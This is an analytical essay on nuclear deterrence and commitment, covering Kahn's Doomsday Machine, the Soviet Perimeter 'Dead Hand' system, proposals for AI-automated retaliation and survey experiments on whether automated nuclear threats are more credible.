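Kroon thinks a rational person can form the intention to retaliate without changing her goals, because she can get angry. She imagines the attack happening after everything she has done to show how much she cares about preventing it, and finds that she wants revenge more than she wants to act sensibly. In that imagined scene she decides to retaliate. She knows it would be pointless, but recognises that she might really do it. So she acquires the weapons and avoids lengthy reviews or delays that would make retaliation difficult. Her opponents know how angry people behave, and they can see that she has left herself able to retaliate.

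Her plan depends on what Kroon calls the fragility of rationality. We don't call someone irrational today just because she would behave irrationally if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Kroon argues that a leader who would become irrational only after a nuclear attack can likewise be fully rational now. If she is attacked and retaliates, she acts irrationally, which Kroon regards as a kind of bad luck. An equally clear-headed leader whose threat prevents the attack is never put in that position.

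In the base game, the threat deters the challenger if it sees more than one chance in eleven that the defender would lose its temper. This makes anger a plausible source of credibility, even for a defender who intends to stay calm.

Anger is not very dependable, however. Kroon admits that people often overestimate how bravely they would act in a crisis, much as film audiences feel braver than they are. He thinks this matters less when the attack would strike at a person's deepest interests, and more when she is protecting somebody else. He says the American promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons always had this problem. Removing delays so that anger can take effect is also dangerous, because a defender who has no time to calm down has little time to discover that the attack was a false alarm.

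It is also debatable whether a person who expects to be overcome by anger really intends to retaliate. Kroon argues that she does, but adds that it may not matter much, because her state of mind can support a serious threat even if it falls short of a rational intention. This answer will probably satisfy a strategist more than a philosopher, since Kavka's paradox concerns what a rational person can intend, while an opponent cares only about what the person making the threat is likely to do.

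MacIntosh imagines a defender who locks itself into an exoskeleton that cannot be removed and that will force the defender's finger onto the button after an attack. The defender would not be choosing to retaliate, so the finger's movement would not be an action and would not have to be rational. Only the decision to put on the exoskeleton would have to be rational. Even Gauthier's later theory permits that decision, although it does not permit the defender to intend to retaliate by choice.

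## Kahn's Doomsday Machine: a deterrent that cannot be called off

Decades before MacIntosh's exoskeleton, the American physicist and nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a machine that would not need anyone to press a button. Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, and he described the machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (Kahn, 1960) gives a shorter account.

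Kahn imagined the United States spending 10 billion dollars on a device that could destroy the earth. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, connected to a computer that received signals from thousands of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. Kahn wouldn't guess exactly how it would work, but he thought it would probably release huge amounts of radioactivity or change the climate. He believed the Americans could have something close to it by 1970, for between 10 and 100 billion dollars, although a few very well-prepared groups might survive.

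Kahn meant this machine partly as satire on people who judged a nuclear force only by how well it would deter an attack, and he wasn't proposing that anyone build it.

### Six things to ask of a deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on the first five.

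The Doomsday Machine would be as frightening as any deterrent could be, and it would threaten the leader who decides whether to attack. Most deterrents kill populations and may spare that leader, but if Khrushchev ordered an attack on the machine's owner, he would die too.

The Doomsday Machine is inexorable because the enemy can do almost nothing to prevent the explosion. The signal that sets off the device travels faster than the shock wave from an attack on it. The machine has one simple thing to do, whereas bombers and missiles have to carry out a complicated plan in the chaos after a nuclear attack. It also involves no human being who might take pity on the enemy's population or give in to new threats, which solves the defender's problem in the base game.

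The machine was persuasive because even a very simple-minded opponent could understand it, and it was cheap compared with what the United States already spent on weapons. Kahn thought it was less likely to go off by mistake than missile submarines, land-based missiles or bombers kept in the air, because it had few buttons and its designers could see where trouble might arise. He still thought the risk was too high to accept.

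The machine failed the last test because it was "not sufficiently controllable". If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Putting leaders in charge of the switch wouldn't have satisfied Kahn, because he didn't believe any Western government would pay billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power to end the world.

Control is hard to add afterwards, because a leader who can call off the retaliation after a false alarm can also call it off after a real attack. Kahn thought most decision makers would accept surrender, or a large risk of surprise attack, rather than buy the machine. In two years of briefings, he found that nearly everyone rejected it except some scientists and engineers who cared too much about making deterrence as effective as possible.

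Kahn also argued that a military briefing covering only the first five qualities could make the Doomsday Machine look like the best choice available. He concluded that either some of the real weapons then under discussion were also unacceptable or people were discussing them in the wrong way, and he thought both were very likely true.

### The price of a small chance of accident

By the base game's rough estimate, even an automatic machine that deters every attack is worth having only if the chance of an accident is below 10%, because the defender would lose only 10 by yielding.

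The machine would still deter the challenger at much higher risks of accident than that. With a 5% chance of an accident, the chance of explosion after an attack needs to rise only to 13.6% to deter the challenger, and a machine that is certain to respond would deter even if the chance of an accident were 50%. The risk of accident therefore makes the machine a bad choice for its owner long before it is high enough to stop the machine from deterring the challenger. An owner who checks only whether the challenger is still deterred will miss this.

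The 10% limit applies to the whole time the machine is switched on, so a small yearly risk matters.

| Chance of an accident each year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 1 year |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | about 10.5 years |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | about 105 years |

At 1% a year, the total chance passes 10% during the eleventh year. Kahn used similar figures for accidental war in general. He said it would be hard to convince him that the chance was above 1 in 10 a year, but that even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory, because sooner or later someone would have to change the situation or expect a war.

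The same is true of the machine's owner. After eleven years, the expected loss from the risk it has taken is greater than what it would have lost by yielding on the first day. If it now dismantles the machine, the challenger will attack and the owner will lose the 10 anyway. The machine can give its owner time to reach a settlement or to build an ordinary army strong enough to make an attack fail, but it is a poor choice for an owner that expects to rely on it forever.

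The risk grows faster if the other side builds one too. Either machine would kill everybody, so each country bears the risk of both. If each machine has a 1% chance of an accident each year, and the accidents are independent, the cumulative chance of an accident passes 10% in a little over five years.

These figures favor the machine, because they assume that the challenger would certainly attack without it. If the chance of an attack were only 20%, the defender would expect to lose 2 without the machine, and could accept at most a 2% chance of an accident. At an accident risk of 1% a year, the machine would reach that limit in about two years. In *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, Wohlstetter (2010) mentions a choice between an invulnerable nuclear force with a 1% risk of starting a war by accident and one that is safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack.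 Most people preferred the second. On the base payoffs, that choice makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of the clever attack is below 10%, because a 1% risk of accidental war is an expected loss of 1, the same as a 10% chance of attack.

The payoffs also leave out everyone else on earth. If the defender cares enough about the rest of the world for the explosion to count as −1,000 instead of −100, it can accept only a 1% total chance of an accident, which it would reach in a single year. Kahn made a similar argument using death tolls. He thought the United States and its allies would reluctantly accept that a failure of deterrence might kill one or two hundred million people. But he thought they would not buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion, even if it made deterrence more reliable, and would seriously consider less effective weapons instead.

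The Doomsday Machine is more reliable than it needs to be in the base game. If there are no accidents, any chance of explosion above 9.1% deters the challenger, so a bomb with a one-in-four chance of exploding would work as well. If the challenger misjudged and attacked anyway, the defender would lose 32.5 on average with that bomb, instead of 100 with the Doomsday Machine. The extra certainty helps only if the opponent wants the prize very badly or finds the present situation almost as bad as war, or if the defender doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces.

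### Choosing what sets it off

A trigger that counts nuclear explosions is fairly cautious. People in Kahn's time worried that a radar operator might start a war by mistaking geese for bombers or a meteorite for a missile. Kahn thought this very unlikely unless one side carelessly installed a weapon system that reacted quickly and couldn't be recalled. Nobody can recall the Doomsday Machine either, but an attack cannot destroy it, so its designers can have it respond to explosions instead of radar warnings.

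But counting explosions doesn't reveal who caused them. Kahn imagines an American submarine accidentally firing missiles at the United States. He worries that the Soviet leaders, seeing the explosions, might attack because they don't believe the Americans will wait to find out what happened. If the United States had a Doomsday Machine and five of the missiles exploded, the world would end without either government deciding anything.

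A single person could also defeat the purpose of the machine. Kahn discusses the novel *Red Alert*, in which an American general decides on his own to attack the Soviet Union. The general has an incurable illness, so the threat of death does little to deter him. If a Soviet general attacked the United States in the same way, he would set off the machine even though his government was thoroughly deterred.

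Kahn considered whether a third country might deliberately start a war between the two great powers. He doubted that an ambitious country would do this to improve its position, partly because the great powers would probably build many stops into their systems before all-out war. The Doomsday Machine has no such stops. A third country would have little reason to set it off, since its own people would die, but it might threaten to. Any government that could explode five bombs over the United States could make this threat without building a machine of its own. The threat would have the usual problem of credibility, but the machine would make the threatened disaster much larger.

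The threshold of five explosions is also a compromise. It keeps the accidental explosion of one stored American bomb from ending the world, but it lets an enemy explode four bombs without setting off the machine. Kahn describes a hostile country that punishes the United States by destroying two or three of its major cities. If that country used one bomb per city, the machine would not go off, so the United States would still need other weapons to deter the attack. It would need them even more to deter attacks with ordinary weapons, which the computer doesn't count.

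### A criminal code for the Soviet Union

Kahn's second device, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, was meant to cover these lesser attacks. The United States would give the computer full information about world affairs and publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing in great detail everything the Soviets were forbidden to do. If the computer detected any violation, it would blow up the world. Kahn says logicians might think this solved every problem of deterrence, since it drew a line the Soviets would not dare to cross.

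The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from having a Doomsday Machine. Even if the Americans published first and the Soviets believed them, Kahn thought it impossible to define lesser provocations in a way that was both useful and unambiguous, and the world would end the first time the two sides interpreted a rule differently.

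A long code makes such a disagreement likely even if each rule is quite clear. Suppose a code contains 100 rules, and each has one chance in a thousand of producing a fatal disagreement in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.5% a year, which would use up almost all of the defender's 10% limit in the first year. A shorter code would be safer for the defender but leave the challenger free to advance in small steps, as in Slantchev's example of West Berlin.

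Kahn found the same difficulty in threats of general nuclear war over minor provocations, which were bound to happen despite the threats. In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn argues that America's allies would find such a threat too dangerous to live with if they believed it and would not feel protected if they didn't. He concluded that the West needed limited forces to deal with limited attacks.

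A Doomsday Machine may be more useful to a country that wants to commit small provocations than to one that wants to prevent them. Its owner could attack its neighbours and threaten anyone who interfered, knowing that nobody would dare to launch an all-out attack. Kahn thought this a much more likely use of the machine than threatening to end the world unless other countries obeyed. Even if the victim could retaliate in a limited way, the exchange might hurt one side more than the other. He supposed that losing two or three cities would ruin the party in power in the United States but would only seriously inconvenience China's government.

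Kahn didn't expect either superpower to build the machine, because both were fairly satisfied with their position and had a lot to lose. (The Soviet Union later built a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter.) Kahn was more worried about a desperate or very ambitious country that might become rich and technically capable within one to three decades. Time magazine reported a similar concern from the physicist W. H. Clark, who thought weapons close to Doomsday Machines were already cheap and simple enough for smaller nations to build.

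Building the machine could itself provoke an attack. Kahn says some people would find the machine more provocative than an attack, because it might kill more people. In the base game, the challenger also has a reason to act quickly, because it can gain 10 by attacking before the machine is ready. Once the machine is working, the challenger's best option is to hold back and live with the risk of an accident. Since the machine would take years to build, a country that started one during a crisis would probably not finish in time to use it.

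### Killing each other instead of everyone

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a reprinted excerpt from Kahn's book, also describes a Homicide Pact Machine, which Kahn called the Suicide Pact Machine in his article. Each side prepares to destroy the other, and neither buys effective defences for its own population, so an all-out attack automatically destroys both sides. Neutral countries would much prefer this arrangement to the Doomsday Machine. Kahn thought politicians and military officers also preferred it, because they would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own.

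This difference changes nothing for the two players in the base game, because an attack followed by retaliation still gives each of them −100. Kahn therefore thought the pact had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form, and he considered it more dangerous because people no longer found it strange. He said it had half intentionally been NATO policy and had recently come very close to becoming official American policy.

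The pact depends on each side leaving itself exposed. If the challenger builds shelters that reduce its loss from 100 to 40, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises from 9.1% to 20% (10/50). Kahn saw no sign that the Soviets had stopped trying to survive and fight a nuclear war, so the Americans might have kept to a bargain that the Soviets had never accepted.

Kahn also saw that protecting one's own people could make a threat more believable. Suppose the Soviet army invaded Western Europe and the Americans couldn't stop it with limited measures. The Americans might be unwilling to use nuclear weapons while 60 million people in their 50 largest cities were exposed to Soviet retaliation. But if they evacuated the cities and put their forces on alert, they could issue an ultimatum that the Soviets would have good reason to believe, because with far fewer lives at risk, the Americans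 might prefer a nuclear war to the loss of Europe. The ultimatum would then be a warning, and the Americans would remain free to change their minds.

The ultimatum wasn't safe either. Kahn admitted that the Soviets might respond by striking first, or might wait for the Americans to back down and find that they didn't. But unlike with the Doomsday Machine, the Americans could still stop if the invasion ended or they discovered a mistake.

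### A machine that nobody has heard of

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has a Doomsday Machine. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, explains in an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick took the idea from Kahn and had discussed it with him. The Soviet leader in the film has installed the machine without telling anyone. A secret machine has all the risks of a public one but, as the president's scientific adviser, Dr. Strangelove, points out, it is useless as a deterrent.

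Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to discuss real weapons that have to be kept secret. If one country can disable another's missiles electronically, revealing the method may allow the other country to fix the weakness. The film's Soviet government had no such reason for secrecy, because its machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it.

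Announcing the machine might not have been enough, though. An American general in the film dismisses the ambassador's story as a communist trick, and Green and Long expect real governments to react similarly to claims about hidden weapons. A country can test a missile to show that it works, but a full test of a Doomsday Machine would destroy the world. Kahn's quality of persuasiveness covers only part of the problem, because even a simple-minded opponent who understands what the machine would do may still doubt that it exists.

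Kahn imagined one way around this for a country that wanted to blackmail the world. It could start lowering the earth's temperature by five degrees a year, using a process that only it could reverse. Other governments could watch the damage grow and judge whether the country was serious while there was still time to give in.

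## The Soviet Perimeter system and whether automated threats are believed

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate after its leaders were dead, and kept it secret, like the government in Kubrick's film. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Unlike Kahn's machine, it was normally switched off, and according to most accounts, a person had to carry out the last step.

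In the base game, the defender survives to choose its response. But Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike, in which American missiles might kill them before they could order retaliation. In 1992 the former Soviet official Vitalii Kataev said that the leadership in Moscow was the only possible target for American Pershing II missiles, because Pershing IIs could not reach most Soviet missiles. He said this while taking part in an interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

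### From the switch to the launch

The American journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the arms race called *The Dead Hand* (2009), described the sequence in an interview quoted by Daily Kos (2009). A Soviet leader who received warning of an attack could switch Perimeter on instead of deciding about retaliation in the six or ten minutes he had left. The decision would then pass to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. Korobushin also said that the system was normally off and that the Soviet command would activate it only in a crisis.

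Once it was on, the system watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. *Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), lists radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, while Korobushin mentioned light, radioactivity and blast pressure. If the readings pointed to an attack, the system tested its links to the General Staff, the Soviet high command. It stayed dormant if the links still worked, according to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. If the General Staff didn't answer, the officers in the bunker gained the authority to launch.

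Hoffman said the officers had a checklist of three conditions that had to hold before they could order retaliation: the switch had been turned on, contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had been lost, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Their order didn't depend on the ordinary communications network, which an attack would probably have wrecked. Korobushin said special command rockets, kept in heavily protected silos, would fly into orbit and send launch codes to all the remaining missiles.

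Perimeter would not have transferred any authority while the leaders were still in contact, even after the five explosions that would set off Kahn's machine, so the leaders could have negotiated, retaliated or waited. Requiring both a detected attack and a loss of contact also gives some protection against a faulty instrument. Suppose in a crisis the sensors have one chance in 1,000 of falsely reporting an attack, and the links to the leadership have one chance in 100 of failing. If the two faults are unrelated, both will happen in only one crisis in 100,000. But one bomb exploding near Moscow, by accident or because a third country sent it, might trigger the sensors and cut the links at the same time.

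### How automatic it was

The accounts broadly agree on the switch, the sensors and the fear of decapitation, but they disagree about whether there were any officers in the chain and, if so, whether they had a real decision to make.

Korobushin gave the most alarming account, saying in December 1992 that a system then in place would automatically launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all the command centres and killed all the leaders. According to David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book, the Soviets drew up a fully automatic system but had second thoughts and built a semi-automatic one that left the decision to three duty officers.

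Part of the disagreement is about names. The Independent's book review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, uses "Dead Hand" for the abandoned design, in which computers would have ordered the retaliation, and "Perimeter" for the system that entered service. Korobushin used "Dead Hand" for the system he said was in place. Names don't explain all of the disagreement, because Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague, has claimed that the Soviets deployed an automatic Dead Hand and that it still exists. A set of online reading notes, *Key points from The Dead Hand, David E. Hoffman*, points out that this may contradict Hoffman.

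Korobushin is a serious witness because he was responsible for the missile forces' control systems. But the record of his interview is a summary prepared from the interviewer's notes, with only a few sentences on the Dead Hand. He may have meant partly that the missiles would launch without their crews, since the command rockets sent the codes directly, but this doesn't quite fit his statement that the sensors would trigger the rockets. Hoffman's version is more detailed and agrees with the account that the American journalist Nicholas Thompson published in Wired in September 2009. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of that account, the last step was left to a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. The evidence favours a human at the last step, but it isn't strong enough to rule out an automatic mode.

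Soviet commanders seem to have thought that the difference mattered. According to Kirkus Reviews, they pushed for a computerised design because they worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. A junior officer whose government has just been destroyed would face the same problem as the defender in the base game. But he doesn't have to be very dependable to deter an attack, since on the base payoffs a one-in-ten chance that he would launch is enough.

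The officer is more useful as a protection against mistakes. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and didn't pass the warning on. An officer in the Perimeter bunker would have had less information, since he would have had no contact with the outside world. If he only worked through the checklist, he would add little to what a computer could do. He could prevent a mistaken war only by refusing to launch when the checklist allowed it, which is what the commanders were afraid of.

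### A deterrent the enemy had not heard of

Perimeter seems to have had the same defect as the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which couldn't deter anyone because it was secret. IEEE Spectrum calls Perimeter an open secret from 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Korobushin's interview became public only in 2009, when the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, released it with the rest of the study. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson said American and Russian officials were still reluctant to discuss the system. When he described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." His reply makes it hard to believe that fear of Perimeter had shaped American policy, though it doesn't prove that American intelligence had missed the system.

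The Soviets may have kept quiet to protect the system. An enemy who knew about the bunker and the command rockets could have tried to destroy or jam them, which is the problem Green and Long describe. The people who built Perimeter also may not have been thinking much about messages to Washington. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether Soviet strategy had used a concept of deterrence, he said that perhaps the leadership had one, but that the military had based all its calculations on launching its missiles while the enemy's were still in flight.

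Perimeter may also have been meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too soon. Suppose a leader thinks failing to answer a real attack would be as bad as starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and scores each at −100. If waiting means he will certainly die without retaliating, he does better to launch whenever the warning is more likely than not to be true. Suppose instead that he can switch on a system that will retaliate after his death nine times out of ten. If the attack is real, waiting now scores −10 on average, instead of −100. He should therefore launch early only if he is more than about 91% sure the warning is true (100/110).

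For this to work, only the Soviet leader had to know about the system and trust it, so it could be kept secret from the Americans. Perimeter's secrecy is therefore easier to explain if the system was meant to restrain its owners rather than frighten the enemy.

Restraint may not have been the main reason for building Perimeter. Korobushin said the Soviets designed their control systems chiefly to be able to launch as soon as they detected American launches, and he believed they had achieved this. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites. Perimeter gave a leader a reason to wait but left him able to launch immediately. The leadership may also have wanted to be sure of retaliation for its own sake, or planned to reveal the system in a crisis.

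Perimeter may still exist. Thompson said in 2009 that it was in place but on lower alert, and Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own dead hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), they argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple the command system before anyone gave an order. They suggested an automated response system based on artificial intelligence, so that an enemy could not expect to escape retaliation by striking quickly.

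Even writers who see benefits in AI for nuclear forces have mostly opposed letting it decide whether to use the weapons. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could improve early warning, help find weaknesses in a country's own command system and make arms control easier to verify. They still wanted accountable people to choose the targets and make the decision to launch.

A common objection is that the system could make a mistake that nobody catches. Petrov caught a false alarm, but people tend to trust computers too much, and the next officer might not question the warning. A machine may also act before anyone can intervene, and the damage from a nuclear strike would be permanent. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading temporarily wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes.

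Unlike Perimeter's fixed rules, a machine learning system needs training data, and developers have almost none from real nuclear wars. The data they do have may be biased. In the 1980s the Soviets used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and they fed it selected information that tended to confirm their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz say this contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

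An enemy might also interfere with the system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand opponents who manipulate its input data, and that developers have found this very hard to achieve. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran war games with officers, officials and academics in which some teams could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command network. Many did, and in one scenario 11% to 21% of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. An automated system that an enemy believed it could disable might therefore invite the attack it was meant to prevent.

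Lowther and McGiffin's argument is strongest if a first strike could leave the United States unable to respond. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) instead recommends making sure that enough weapons and commanders survive to retaliate, partly because this would reduce the temptation to automate. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave subordinates authority to launch in certain circumstances, which deals with decapitation without a computer but relies on the subordinates' judgement. The introduction to ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI* includes the view that the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command but Russia does. It also raises the possibility that AI could make submarines easier to find, which would weaken the case for relying on them to retaliate.

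### Promises to keep a human in control

By 2026 the United States, China, Britain and France had all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia, which inherited Perimeter, had not. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to make such decisions.

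These commitments are fairly weak. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They called for a binding treaty that would include more of the nine nuclear-armed states and require each member to write the ban into its own law. They acknowledged that other countries would find it extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to verify that a government was complying, but thought governments would have more to lose by breaking a formal promise.

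A promise of human control could still allow a system like Perimeter. If Hoffman is right, people in the bunker would have made the final decision, but they would have been junior officers following a checklist, cut off from everyone who could have told them what was happening. A rule that requires only that some human take part doesn't specify who that person is, what they must know or whether they are free to refuse.

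### Testing the threat on British politicians

If automation didn't make nuclear threats more believable, governments would have less reason to break such promises. The Soviets didn't use Perimeter to make public threats, so history provides little evidence about whether automation has this effect. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore tested it in three survey experiments, registering their predictions in advance.

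| Study | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 members of the UK public | September 2023 |
| 2 | about 1,060 members of the UK public | February 2024 |
| 3 | 117 UK Members of Parliament | October 2024 |

All the participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain is bound to help defend it. Putin wants to keep NATO from using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Russia is the invader, but in the base game it counts as the defender because it makes the threat to prevent the other side's next move.

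The researchers compared three versions of the threat. In the ambiguous version, Putin warns NATO not to attack his forces and adds that Russia's early-warning systems could detect an attack, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, he says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In the automated version, he makes the same threat but announces that an AI system will launch the weapon if it detects NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

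Members of the public read the ambiguous version first, then either the explicit threat under human control or the automated one. The MPs read all three, with the last two in random order. Study 1 stated plainly who would make the final decision, Putin or a computer. The researchers removed those sentences from the later studies, which made the difference between the two threats less obvious and the test harder.

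Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said how strongly they supported intervening despite the threat, which measured its effectiveness.

In Study 1, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Making the threat explicit also reduced support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, it raised the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack from about 34% to about 39%. This is some evidence against the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's argument that nuclear threats made for offensive purposes fail because nobody believes them.

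The extra effect of automation was less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| | Study 1 (public) | Study 2 (public) | Study 3 (MPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | significantly higher | no significant difference (0.6 points) |
| Willingness to back down | higher; 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | slightly higher, but not significant | higher; support for crossing the line was 9 points lower |
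| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | over 13 points higher | significantly higher | no significant difference (1.6 points) |

The automated threat was both more credible and more effective only in Study 1. In Study 2 it was more credible but had no clear effect on what people wanted Britain to do, while among the MPs it had an effect but was not clearly more credible. In Study 1, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported crossing Putin's line after an explicit threat. The researchers attributed this to Britain's duty to Estonia and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. In their 2026 article they call the changes in opinion "meaningful but modest".

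Compared with the ambiguous threat, the explicit ones also led the public in Study 1 to see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz didn't ask the MPs these questions. Automation didn't significantly add to these effects. They suggest that alarm about Russia was already so high after any explicit nuclear threat that automation could add little. They also note that a country making such a threat would benefit during the crisis, while its opponents would take years to rearm.

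### Why the politicians backed down

The public's fear of accidents makes the results harder to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might help Russia by making its opponents readier to back down, but a risk that is the same whatever NATO does gives NATO no reason to hold back. In the base game, each extra percentage point of risk when the challenger holds raises the chance of explosion needed after an attack to deter one by about 0.9 points. The 13-point rise in the estimated chance of an accident would therefore raise the requirement by about 12 points, cancelling nearly all of the threat's 12.3-point gain in credibility.

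By that calculation, automation should hardly have changed anyone's mind in Study 1, yet the share of participants strongly opposed to intervening almost doubled. Participants may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off if NATO gave way. Fear of an accident would be a good reason to give way only in that case.

The MPs' answers are stranger, because automation made the MPs more willing to back down without changing their estimates of either danger. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. But in the base game only the average probability matters. A challenger who is sure that the risk is 39% should make the same choice as one who thinks it could be anything from 10% to 68%, with an average of 39%. So this explanation works only if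 the MPs dislike uncertainty itself.

The other explanation is that MPs thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters because an automated nuclear threat was unprecedented. If so, automation would have given them an excuse without making Russia's threat more believable. The result may also be partly due to chance. The difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. If automation had no effect, the probability of a difference this large was about 2%, which is reasonably low but not negligible in a study that compared several outcomes.

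### From a questionnaire to a crisis

A survey experiment can isolate the effect of one change, since the participants are assigned at random or see both versions. It can't reproduce the fear, the secret briefings or the pressure from allies that would surround a real decision. Most MPs also wouldn't make that decision, and Schwartz and Horowitz admit that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. If people overestimate how brave they would be, as Kroon believes, a real threat might have more effect than the one in the survey. But a government might also find it harder to abandon an ally where people were actually dying.

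The public's answers are still relevant because politicians pay attention to voters. *Atomic Responsiveness*, which draws on a survey experiment with British parliamentarians, reports that public opinion can both enable and constrain what they are willing to do with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which political elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98% of the time. But the MPs in their own study did not respond as the public did on credibility, so the public's belief in automated threats is weak evidence of what a cabinet would believe.

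The experiments also removed the hardest problem, convincing an enemy that the system is on, by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real government would have trouble proving this because it is unlikely to show an enemy the program's code, which might reveal a weakness, and because leaders have a reputation for wanting to keep control. Schwartz and Horowitz think opponents would find the claim easier to believe if the country were losing a war, or if its ruler were known to distrust his own army.

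The possibility of bluffing makes automated threats harder to believe. If claiming to have an automated system is enough to make other countries back down, a government can make the claim without building the system and avoid the risk of an accident. Other governments will know this. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that one exposed bluff would make later claims less believable, and that a truthful threat might make them more believable.

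## Threatening a risk of disaster: the roped climbers and the Cuban missile crisis

An automatic weapon takes the decision to retaliate away from a leader who might not go through with it. Schelling described another threat that such a leader can make with ordinary weapons, which is to start something dangerous that might end in disaster even if nobody chooses it. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". It is the basis of brinkmanship, which means deterring or coercing an opponent by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

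### Two climbers on one rope

Two climbers share a rope near the edge of a cliff, so if one falls, he will pull the other down with him. One wants to turn back and says he will jump unless the other agrees. The other has no reason to believe him, since the jump would kill them both. But the climber who wants to turn back can walk closer to the edge, where the stones are loose and the wind is strong. He might slip there without meaning to, and his companion can end the danger by agreeing to turn back.

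In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explains that the climbers' threat depends on bad footing. If the ground were firm, the edge clearly marked and neither climber ever dizzy, one could stand right at the edge without frightening the other, because both would know he wouldn't step over it. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) quotes the passage.

The danger has to come from something the threatener doesn't fully control, such as a false alarm, a panicking subordinate or a reckless ally. Someone who says only that he may retaliate admits that he still has a choice, and his opponent will guess that he won't do it. Schelling's version of the threat is closer to "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." To create this kind of danger, a government has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, such as sending more troops or introducing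 new weapons, rather than just announce it.

Threatening a small risk of disaster also suits small provocations, because nobody would believe a threat of certain destruction over them. Schelling pictured the Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off general war, so the danger would grow as the Soviet army crossed one after another.

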